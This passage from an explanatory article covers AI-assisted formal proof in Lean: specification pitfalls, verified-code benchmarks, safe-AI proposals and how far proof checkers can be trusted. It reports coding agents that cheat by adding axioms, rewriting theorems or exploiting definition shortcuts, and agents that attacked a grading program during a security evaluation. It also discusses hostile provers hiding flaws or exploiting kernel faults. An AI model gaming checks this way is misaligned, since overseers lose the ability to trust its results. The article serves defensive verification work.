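Bastounis and colleagues dispute only that the Lean proof certifies OpenAI's written proof, so the 166 written pages need the same scrutiny from other mathematicians as any other paper. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch and has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

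These mismatches are a natural result of how the AI system works. It revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't check whether the proof still follows the paper. If a step in the paper is wrong, replacing it in the Lean proof helps the system get the proof accepted. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether C is true. But a rule that releases the paper along with the Lean proof would give readers many intermediate claims that appear to have been checked but haven't been.

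### Can any AI system translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a limit on faithful translation. A textbook might define n as the smallest natural number for which some polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, then set r = 1/(n + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is ordinary algebra, but it presupposes that n exists.

The equation x + y − n = 0 has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so there is no n without a solution, and r is undefined. A Lean translation can still define n with `sInf`, Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set, which returns 0 for an empty set of natural numbers. Then r equals 1, and Lean confirms that 4 = 4 without revealing that the set was empty.

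A careful translator would refuse such a text. Their theorem is that no program can always tell when to refuse, once the equations may have nine or more unknowns besides n. The proof builds on the solution to a famous problem about whole-number equations:

1. For any program, there is an equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n.
2. So a number n for which the equation has no solution exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.
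3. No program can decide this for all programs, even if it could look up for free whether any given program halts on any given input.

A further theorem makes the problem as hard as one likes by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition.

Bastounis and colleagues summarise this by saying that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem". The theorem is correct, but it applies to a translator that must handle every possible text and may never answer "I don't know". People can't meet that standard either. A translator can also avoid the difficulty by writing the presupposition into the theorem, as "if such an n exists, then". This may not be what the textbook meant, but it makes the assumption explicit. The practical difficulty is that an AI system may not notice the presupposition.

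### Ways to test a formal statement

The simplest remedy is for people to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines of code, as the claim that every zero of a certain function lies on a particular line, except for the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point 1. The function is undefined at 1, but Lean requires a value there, so Mathlib supplies one and the definition excludes the point. A reader who knows the pitfalls can check this in minutes, although checking the definition of the function itself takes longer.

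On 20 November Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof, found with Claude, of the hypothesis. By the next day independent mathematicians had used several checkers to confirm that every step was valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Those checks do not establish that the few lines stating the theorem match the real problem, and the Hindustan Times noted in late November that nobody outside the team had yet reported comparing the two.

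Reading a formal statement takes more effort when its definitions are new. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, rests on sound foundations, and asked five outside physicists to examine it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that they checked whether the Lean code, about a million lines, corresponded to the problem, and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Their work shows that experts can audit a statement without following the proof, but the audit took five experts, chosen by OpenAI, at least two weeks.

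Settling the formal statement before the prover starts can make auditing easier. Some tools for Lean require a "challenge file", which states the theorem with a placeholder for the proof, and reject a proof of anything else. In a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025), the researcher Jason Rute recommended such files for famous open problems, but warned that the statement in the file could be wrong.

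An AI system can help readers spot mistakes in a formal statement by translating it back into English. But this translation may also be unfaithful, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, and a hostile system could describe the statement people wanted instead of the one in the file.

A second remedy is to have two groups formalise the question separately and then prove that their versions agree. Two ways to express that a number n is composite are:

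```
def SplitsA (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = n

def SplitsB (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ d : Nat, 1 < d ∧ d < n ∧ d ∣ n
```

In the second definition, `d ∣ n` means that d divides n. The prover can then supply a proof that the two definitions agree for every n. If the first group had forgotten the condition `1 < b`, no such proof would exist, because 8053 would satisfy the first definition (as 8053 × 1) but not the second.

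The comparison has to cover every n, because any two true theorems can be proved equivalent in Lean, even if one is about fluids and the other about primes. Proving two finished theorems equivalent therefore doesn't show that they mean the same thing. Two groups can also share a misunderstanding. Anyone who worked from Erdős's later wording of problem 124 would have allowed the 1s.

A third remedy is to prove consequences that the correct statement should have. The definition of a composite number should hold for 8051 and fail for 8053. A formal version of the Navier–Stokes equations should allow a fluid at rest with no outside force to stay at rest. A proof from the definitions that no fluid ever has a smooth solution would show that the definitions are wrong. In the January 2026 discussion, a Lean user posted a theorem of that form.

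People can test for contradictory conditions in a similar way, by asking the prover for an example that meets all of them. For the theorem above, it would have to find a number both smaller and larger than 5. This test works only when examples are known. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, no example can meet the conditions of a theorem about a hypothetical counterexample to it, but that may still be the theorem people wanted.

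Tests like these catch the mistakes that someone thought to look for. People can also have the prover look for mistakes by trying to prove the statement trivially or disprove it, as the maintainers of Formal Conjectures do with AlphaProof. Lean can confirm any flaw the prover reports, but a hostile prover can withhold flaws just as it can withhold proofs.

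## Proofs about programs, machines and AI systems

A specification for a program usually has a precondition, which must hold before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. A program that finds a name in a list by repeatedly halving the list has the precondition that the list is in alphabetical order. Its postcondition is that it returns the name's position or correctly reports that the name is missing. A proof that the program meets this specification does not guarantee a correct answer if the list is out of order.

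To prove something about a loop, the prover normally needs an invariant, a fact that stays true however many times the loop has run. If a program computes 83 × 97 by starting a total at 0 and adding 83 to it 97 times, the invariant is that the total is 83k after k additions.

1. Before the first addition k is 0 and the total is 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If the total is 83k, one more addition makes it 83k + 83, which is 83(k + 1), so the invariant still holds.
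3. After 97 additions the total is 83 × 97, or 8051.

The same argument, with a and b in place of 83 and 97, covers every pair of whole numbers, which testing can't do. The hard part is thinking of the invariant.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose people ask for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and give as its postcondition that the output is in increasing order. Lean accepts this:

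```
def lazySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem lazySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (lazySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and returns the empty list. `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that no number in the list is larger than a later one, which is true of an empty list because it contains no numbers.

The specification must also require that the output rearranges the input, written in Lean as `(lazySort xs).Perm xs`. Requiring only that the output be as long as the input would let a program turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0, and requiring only that it contain the same distinct numbers would let a program turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. No proof of the rearrangement property exists for `lazySort`, because the property is false for every nonempty list.

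Preconditions can also be wrong. If the specification for a sorting program assumes that the input is already in order, a program that returns its input unchanged will pass. If it covers only runs that finish, a program that never finishes will also pass. Even the full specification doesn't limit running time. A program could try every rearrangement until it found one in order, and 20 different numbers have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements.

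### How well AI systems write verified code

VERINA is a set of 189 small programming tasks in Lean that separately tests whether a system can write a program, write its specification and prove that the program meets it. *VERINA* (Ye, 2026) reported that OpenAI's o3, initially the best model, got 72.6 per cent of the programs and 52.3 per cent of the specifications right but only 4.9 per cent of the proofs, with one try at each.

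Proof generation has since improved. In December 2025 Harmonic announced that Aristotle, its AI prover, had settled 183 of VERINA's 189 proof tasks. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) reports that Aristotle proved 160 statements and refuted 23 with a counterexample. So 23 tasks paired a program with a specification that it didn't meet, although *VERINA* (2025) describes its samples as human-verified.

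By October 2026 two teams had settled all 189 tasks. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, count either a proof or a refutation as a success. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, count only proofs. Aristotle had refuted 23 of the tasks, so their perfect score is consistent with its results only if someone had since repaired those tasks. Running their system with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about $80 for the whole set, or 42 cents a task.

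*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 161 problems. For each one, a system must write a specification from an English description, prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification, then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. The first systems tested completed all four steps for one problem.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tried again with three newer AI agents, and the best succeeded on 59 problems. Many of the remaining failures were due to flaws in the benchmark. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted all of them. In 15 cases the reference required that "the input is valid and the output is right" when it should have required that "if the input is valid, the output is right". No program can meet the first requirement, because a program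 can't make its input valid. Two more problems could not be solved without settling open mathematical conjectures.

CLEVER's equivalence test also has a loophole, because it counts any two specifications that no program can meet as equivalent. An agent passed the test this way twice, on flawed entries.

Sosso and colleagues therefore also let the agents write their own specifications and prove programs against them. The best agent succeeded on 151 of the 157 entries without defects in their fixed parts, or 96.2 per cent. This figure is less certain than a proof rate because the agents themselves largely judged whether a specification was a fair reading of the English. The auditors inspected these judgements most closely for the strongest agent.

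When the programs were already written and only the proofs remained, Yao and colleagues report solving all 161 problems, and Ganguly and colleagues report solving 113 of the 143 that worked in their version of Lean. The auditors found some of the 161 impossible, so the teams were probably using different editions of the problem set.

The Vericoding benchmark is the largest of the three, with 12,504 specifications in the languages Dafny, Verus and Lean. The prover receives a specification and must write both the program and the proof. In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave nine commercial models five attempts at most tasks (*A benchmark for vericoding*). Between them, the models solved 82 per cent of the Dafny tasks, 44 per cent of the Verus tasks and 27 per cent of the Lean tasks. Dafny and Verus pass routine steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the prover has to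 choose more of them itself.

Those models have since had successors, so the Lean figure surely understates what AI systems can do now. Part of the success was also hollow. When Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of the solved tasks, about 9 per cent had specifications too weak to capture the intent, and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. (Comparing the three languages is risky in any case, because the tasks differ. Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *AlgoVeri*, built a set of 77 standard algorithms with identical requirements in each language for that reason.)

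### Larger programs

Nearly all these tasks involve a single short function. Ganguly and colleagues made harder tasks by having AI write programs in the language Rust, translating them into Lean mechanically and generating statements about them. The translation keeps details that a mathematician would leave out, such as the largest number a variable can hold. The system that had settled every VERINA task proved 52.7 per cent of 2,000 such statements within half an hour each. It proved 84.1 per cent of the claims about special cases, its best category, and 31.0 per cent of the explicit contracts, its worst. Some of the statements it failed to prove may be false, since an AI system wrote them.

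Whole projects are even harder because their proofs depend on one another. On 43 tasks from the Vero collection, ordinary coding agents solved at most three, while a system by Yao and colleagues that tracks dependencies between lemmas solved 26. *SeVerus* (2026) tests agents with less and less of the existing proof to build on. As more of the proof was removed, success fell and cost rose for all three agents tested. In one project, a proof about keeping copies of data consistent across several computers, one agent's failures over many consecutive levels of removal were all due to the same three lemmas.

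Yao and colleagues also saw coding agents cheat on hard problems by adding an axiom or rewriting the theorem, so both teams counted a proof only if it kept the original statement and used only permitted axioms.

### Faults beneath and beside the proof

CompCert is a compiler that translates code written in C into instructions for a processor. Its developers proved in Rocq that the instructions behave as the original code requires. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it and other C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found some wrong results from every other compiler, but found faults in CompCert only in parts that the proof did not cover.

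In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which spread work over several computers, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. Most were where verified code met unverified code, for example where it read from the network or a disk, and the proofs depended on the unverified code working correctly. Others were in the specifications or the verification tools, and none was in the protocols the teams had set out to verify.

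In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved in Lean that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that left its input unchanged could satisfy that theorem too, but lean-zip's proofs also cover the standard compression format.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to find bugs in a verified program. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent testing the program wouldn't know the code was verified. The agent then fed the program malformed files. In 105 million runs, it found no memory faults in the verified code and two faults elsewhere.

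- **In the runtime**, the software underneath every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, but it did the sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps round to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. When a file claimed to hold 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime reserved 23 and went on to read in as many as it was given.
- **In the archive reader**, for which nobody had proved anything. It trusted the size written in a file, so a file of 156 bytes could claim to be enormous and crash the program.

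Release notes from Lean (2026) record a fix for the runtime fault on 14 April. (The kernel has had faults as well, including one that let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted, which Lean fixed in July.)

These cases are good evidence that proof works where people apply it. They also show where a hostile prover would look for weaknesses. Because Lean's logic does not model the runtime's memory, such a prover could supply a correct proof about a program that still triggers a fault in the runtime.

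### Guaranteed safe AI

A program at least runs on a machine that people designed to follow exact rules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the framework behind ARIA's programme, extends proof to systems that act in the physical world. It requires three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which sets out the effects that people will accept;
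- a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The verifier can return a full proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or a guarantee that becomes exact only as the amount of computation grows.

Suppose an AI system drives a van that must never hit a stationary obstacle. The world model assumes that the brakes respond within half a second and then cut the van's speed by at least 4 metres per second every second. At speed v, the van travels at most v/2 metres before the brakes respond and v²/8 metres while braking. The verifier therefore lets the van travel at 10 metres per second only if the road is clear for at least 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres. The proof holds for every van whose brakes are at least that good, so nobody has to measure them exactly.

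If people know only that the brakes fall short on at most one stop in a million, the verifier can instead return a bound on the chance of a shortfall. Over 1,000 stops, the chance of at least one shortfall is at most 1,000 times one in a million, or one in a thousand.

On ice the brakes might cut the speed by only 1 metre per second every second. The van would then need 5 + 50 = 55 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle. The proof is still valid, but the world model it relies on is wrong.

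### Whether anyone can build the world model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson mainly objects that proofs are about symbols and nobody can prove that symbols match the world. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, a prover would need models and measurements of the starting conditions far more accurate than people can get. He adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades and is puzzled that advocates of formal verification in AI safety rarely discuss them.

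In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that proofs of this kind would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and that the function of much human RNA is still unknown. This bears directly on Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which DNA synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety. The speaker likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but thinks it would not be competitive as a replacement for general-purpose AI and would not remove the need for other safety work.

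*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a partial answer. The model need only describe the effects that bear on the specification, and it should err on the side of caution. The verifier can also work with a whole set of models at once. In the van's case, people could account for ice by assuming the worst braking they have ever measured. This handles uncertainty about a known quantity, but not something nobody thought to include, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car. A van that always allows for ice would also drive needlessly slowly in summer.

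Advocates of provable safety have also answered Dickson directly. One conceded that the rare use of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles, but argued that the past is a poor guide because attackers will soon be far more powerful and AI systems far better at mathematics. The benchmark results support the claim about mathematics. But better mathematics makes proofs easier to produce, and Dickson's complaint is about measurements and missing laws, which a prover can't supply by reasoning.

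Another reply is that engineers can design machines to be easy to verify. Chip designers, for example, split a circuit for dividing numbers into cases, and a program then proved it correct in seven and a half hours. But they still rely on simulation for an entire chip, even after decades of effort and even though chips are built to follow exact rules.

Dickson is right that no proof can by itself guarantee what happens in the physical world, but this objection is stronger in some cases than in others. Engineers know a good deal about brakes, and the van could measure its braking as it drives and slow down when the assumption fails. Nobody has a comparable model for checking the effects of a new molecule on the human body.

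### Proofs about neural networks

In most of these proposals, the proof is about what an AI system produces or does, and no one has to understand the network. Researchers have also tried to prove properties of the networks themselves.

The main difficulty shows up in a network with two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1. One neuron computes x − y and the other computes y − x, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The network adds the two outputs. Can the sum exceed 1?

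A quick method bounds each neuron separately. Each outputs at most 1, so the total is at most 2, but this bound is too loose to answer the question. An exact method splits the problem into cases. If x is at least y, the second neuron outputs 0 and the total is x − y, which is at most 1. Otherwise the first neuron outputs 0 and the total is y − x, which is also at most 1. So the answer is no. But each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

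In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of 300-neuron networks built as prototypes for warning aircraft of collisions, including that a network's score for "no danger" stays within a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Their method avoided splitting most neurons into separate on and off cases. Later tools combine quick bounds with selective splitting and can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They prove much narrower properties of these classifiers, typically that tiny changes to one particular picture won't change its label.

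Another approach gives only a bound on probability. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter added random noise to a picture thousands of times and took the network's most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the same label to a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no change to the picture smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the majority answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, this limit is about 0.5.

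Since p is estimated from a sample, each guarantee has a chance of being wrong, set at one in a thousand. With a network of about 25 million parameters, the method certified correct answers against changes smaller than 0.5 for 49 per cent of the test pictures in ImageNet, a large standard collection. The method doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it works for networks of any size, but the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the network on its own.

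Proofs about transformers have been harder to produce. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers, each with a single layer and trained to pick the largest number from a short list. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of how the network worked, and they accumulated more small approximation errors. These models were far smaller than GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters.

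Besides their size, chatbots are hard to verify because they accept any text and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful reply for a proof to rule out. By contrast, people can write down what a collision warning system must never do, because it has only a handful of inputs with known ranges.

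## How proof checkers work and how far they can be trusted

A proof about a fluid or a compression program is useful only if the checker would reject an invalid one. Lean processes a proof in several stages, and its designers arranged them so that errors in most of the software can't make a false theorem pass.

### From source text to an accepted theorem

The following theorem states that if a and b are both greater than 1, then b and a are too.

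```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) (h : 1 < a ∧ 1 < b) :
    1 < b ∧ 1 < a := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

Here `h` names a proof of the assumption, and `h.1` and `h.2` are its two halves. The lines after `by` are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal in two, and each `exact` line supplies a proof of one half. Lean then goes through these stages:

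1. It elaborates the statement, which means that it fills in what the writer left out. For example, it works out that 1 is a natural number and that `<` is the usual order on natural numbers.
2. It runs the tactics, which build a proof term, a single expression that contains the whole proof. Here the term is `fun a b h => And.intro h.right h.left`, a function that takes two numbers and a proof `h` and returns a proof of the conclusion.
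3. The kernel works out what the term proves and compares that with the statement. `And.intro` joins a proof of P and a proof of Q into a proof of "P and Q". Since `h.right` proves 1 < b and `h.left` proves 1 < a, the term proves 1 < b ∧ 1 < a, as required. If a faulty tactic had put the halves the other way round, the kernel would have rejected the term.
4. On request, Lean lists the axioms that the proof uses. For `swap` there are none.

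Most of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, rests on three standard axioms: statements that imply each other are equal, one can pick a member from any non-empty collection, and objects that a construction groups as equivalent become equal in the result. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on. You can also use this list to find unfinished proofs, because Lean treats `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom.

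### Why a small kernel can vouch for a huge proof

The kernel receives only the finished term, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote it. The kernel accepts only steps that follow from definitions and theorems it has already accepted. So if its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, the last step of a proof is as reliable as the first, however long the proof is.

People therefore need to trust only the kernel's rules and the program that applies them. In a 2024 discussion archived by the Lean community, a contributor said that program was a couple of thousand lines of C++. Errors in Lean's tactics, its editor or the AI prover should at worst produce a proof that the kernel rejects. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write checkers, gives this as the reason for isolating a small kernel.

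Isabelle achieves the same thing by making a theorem a special kind of value in its programming language. Only a few trusted functions can create one, so a tactic has to build every theorem by calling them. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching text, points out that neither design is automatically sound. An error in one trusted function would let false theorems into Isabelle, just as an error in the kernel would in Lean.

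### Gödel's theorems and proof checkers

Gödel's theorems do not rule out reliable proof checkers, though people sometimes conclude that they do because they confuse finding a proof with checking one. Some true statements have no proof, so a prover may search forever, but a checker only has to go through a finished proof.

Checking a short Lean proof can still take a long time, because the proof may require an enormous calculation. Since September 2026, Lean's kernel has by default refused to compute whole numbers larger than 128 megabytes. People can also set a time limit and reject any proof that exceeds it, which may exclude a true answer but won't cause a false one to be accepted.

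Gödel's second theorem does impose a limit. Lean's axioms, like those of ZFC, can't prove their own consistency if they are consistent. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) works out what depends on this. A checked proof establishes that the statement is a theorem, and in general the theorem is true only if the axioms are sound. For claims that some mechanical test succeeds for every whole number, which logicians call Π₁, consistency is enough:

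1. Suppose the axioms prove that every number passes the test, but the claim is false.
2. Then some number fails, and the axioms can also prove that it fails, simply by carrying out the test.
3. The axioms now prove a contradiction, so they are not consistent.

"This program never crashes, whatever its input" is a claim of this kind if a calculation can confirm a crash. In 2019 the logician Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory remains consistent when we also assume that certain very large infinite sets exist. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction in that extended theory, and a contradiction there would not be an error in the checker.

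### What people still have to trust

An accepted proof can be wrong if any part of the trusted base is at fault.

- **The axioms.** The standard ones may contradict one another, or a prover may have added one of its own.
- **The kernel.** A programming error may let an invalid step through. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in Lean, calls this a soundness bug.
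- **The runtime and its libraries.** These manage the kernel's memory and its arithmetic on large numbers. Lean now refuses to build with old versions of GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, because errors in them could make it accept false results in rare cases.
- **The compiler.** Lean can settle a long calculation by compiling it, running it and having the kernel take the result on trust. This is faster than working through the calculation in the kernel, but it adds the whole compiler to the trusted base. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), errors there have already led to proofs of false statements.
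- **The hardware.** A memory error could turn a rejection into an acceptance. Repeating the check on another machine guards against this, though not against a design fault that both machines share.
- **The display of the statement.** People read the text on the screen, but the kernel checks the elaborated version. A library can define its own notation, so the symbol `<` need not mean the usual order.

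In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which includes a screenshot of Lean's display marking a nonsensical proof as checked. The fault was in the compiled code that handles text, outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have repaired it.

### Soundness faults

Faults in kernels are rare but not new. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported that Coq, now called Rocq, averaged one critical fault a year. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, acknowledges in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic, that people have found soundness faults in Isabelle too.

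In the summer of 2026, AI systems began finding faults in Lean much faster. On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting this fault required a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to cheat.

The next fault was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, although it did not refute the conjecture. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a plain falsehood and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour. Leonardo de Moura's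 account, excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the fault to how the kernel handled a complicated kind of data type.

A second checker, Nanoda, also accepted the disproof. It was written separately in Rust and did not share the kernel's fault, but it had a different one. According to Lean's release notes, Kumar's file exploited both faults at once.

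In his title, Paulson asks why so much has to be in the kernel. Isabelle builds such data types from simpler ones outside its kernel, so an error in that code should cause a failure rather than a false theorem. The drawback is that the software outside the kernel has to do more work.

On 14 September the developers repaired three more faults, two in the kernel and one in the runtime, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) also records which other checkers would have caught them:

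| Fault | Nanoda | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, memory of earlier comparisons | Caught it | A new checker, lean-inductive-models, also caught it |
| Kernel, a missing test on some expressions | Accepted the false proof | Lean4Lean probably did not have the fault |
| Runtime, management of memory | Unaffected | Any checker that does not use Lean's runtime was unaffected |

Nanoda would have stopped two of the three. The developers also added tests to the kernel so that it now double-checks some of the rules it generates.

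### Proofs that were not proofs

AI systems have also had unchecked proofs accepted without any fault in the kernel. Before version 4.20, an error in one of Lean's search tactics let it report success when the kernel had never checked a finished theorem, and without the usual warning about a missing proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes how a test of AI provers could credit them with such results.

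*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a case in which a group of AI agents passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks through a shortcut in a definition. The kernel correctly accepted those proofs, because the statements followed from the definitions as written. Listing the axioms that a proof uses doesn't reveal such a shortcut, since a definition is not an axiom, so someone has to read the definition.

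Neither case requires a model that intends to deceive. When developers train a model by rewarding accepted proofs, they reward any method of getting a proof accepted, including exploiting a mistake. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* therefore recommends using the strictest available checks during training as well as in the final test.

### Honest and hostile provers

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out a series of checks, each stricter than the one before. It distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

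| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel accepts the theorem | Catches gaps in this proof and errors in tactics | Gaps and extra axioms in earlier results that the proof uses |
| A list of axioms | Catches placeholders and extra axioms in those earlier results too | Code that adds a theorem without the kernel's approval |
| lean4checker, which runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Catches theorems added in that way | Files corrupted on purpose, or code that takes over the computer |
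| comparator, with a second checker | Catches a substituted statement, hostile code and faults in only one checker | A fault in every checker used, a leak in the sandbox, or a wrong statement |

The last two rows matter because Lean's tactics are programs, so anyone who builds a stranger's file also runs the stranger's code. After that, the computer's own report of success means little. In 2025, in a discussion archived by the Lean community, Jason Rute proposed a checker for such cases. It would compare each proved theorem with a reference copy of the statement. It would not use Lean's ordinary axiom report, which he considered part of the user interface and so open to errors.

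The tool comparator now does much of this.

1. People write a challenge file containing the statement.
2. Comparator builds the prover's files in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that the code should not be able to leave.
3. It exports the finished proof terms as plain data, which contains nothing to run.
4. Outside the sandbox, Lean's kernel, a second checker or both examine the data. Comparator also confirms that the theorem matches the challenge file and uses only permitted axioms.

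The manual recommends this procedure for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". In August 2026, Anthropic called comparator the standard validation tool when it announced a proof that Claude had helped to formalise.

An oracle that must supply proofs would need at least this much protection, because a hostile prover has good reason to attack the checker. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July, they attacked the grading program first. The oracle's operators should also run comparator with a second checker because, according to the Lean Language Reference, some of the kernel faults repaired that summer could get past comparator when it relied on Lean's kernel alone.

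### Independent and verified checkers

By late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, listed 36 entries in languages from Rust to COBOL. Having many checkers is useful because an error in one is unlikely to be present in another, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

That is reasonable for accidental errors, but less so for shared misunderstandings. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that students had written separately, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and people who write new Lean checkers often study the existing ones. This may be why nanoda accepted one of the false proofs that OpenAI's models found in September.

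Another defence is to prove the checker itself correct. Carneiro wrote a kernel in Lean, proved parts of it correct, and reports that the work has already exposed one soundness fault. In *Lean4Lean* (2024) he explains that ordinary testing seldom finds such faults because they tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of. For Rocq, *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* presents a verified checker for most of the system's logic. While writing the proof, the team discovered that the official checker rejected some valid input, and its developers then fixed the problem.

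A verified checker still depends on the compiler, the hardware and a correct description of the logic. Lean's axioms, if consistent, also cannot prove that a checker for all of Lean never accepts a proof of a contradiction. Doing so would prove their own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Such a proof must therefore assume something beyond those axioms or cover a checker that accepts less than Lean does.

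The checks on Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis combined these defences. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Lean and Mathlib communities' announcement of 21 November, which certified both the theorem's statement and its proof. They had run several checkers on exported data, including con-leche and con-ron, which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. A Russian report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), adds that Lean4Lean had accepted all 175,187 modules and that two comparison tools had confirmed the main theorems' statements. This comparison answers the doubts that some press reports still raised about the theorem's statement later in November.

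### How much confidence the record justifies

The Arena tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs. Lean's official kernel and nanoda reject all of them, while nine of the 36 entries accept at least one. The 97 are not a random sample of invalid proofs, since many of them target known mistakes, and checker authors can download them and fix whatever fails. Even if they were a random sample, a checker that wrongly accepted 3 per cent of all invalid proofs would have about a one in twenty chance of rejecting all 97.

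Combining two checkers doesn't give a simple figure either, because a hostile prover looks for a false proof that both accept, such as Kumar's file. If each checker had a one in a thousand chance of accepting a false proof, and their errors were independent, both would accept a random false proof one time in a million, but that figure doesn't apply to a proof chosen to pass both.

The three faults repaired in September could be triggered only by deliberately constructed input, so they are unlikely to affect a mathematician honestly checking her own work. She has much more reason to worry that her formal statement is wrong, because people have often found such errors.

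The same record gives less reason for confidence when the prover is hostile. People using AI systems found five soundness faults in Lean in under eight weeks, while the historical average for Coq is about one a year. Lean and Coq differ, but the higher rate probably reflects how hard people were looking more than the quality of Lean's code. Each repair leaves fewer faults for a hostile prover to exploit, but nobody knows how many remain or how many a more capable AI system could find.

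People can keep the exported proof and check it again whenever someone fixes a bug in the checker or writes a new one, so a false proof that passes today may fail later. This is a strong safeguard for a theorem in pure mathematics, because little depends on the theorem in the meantime, but a weaker one for an answer that people use immediately.

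## Checking answers by running code, builds and experiments

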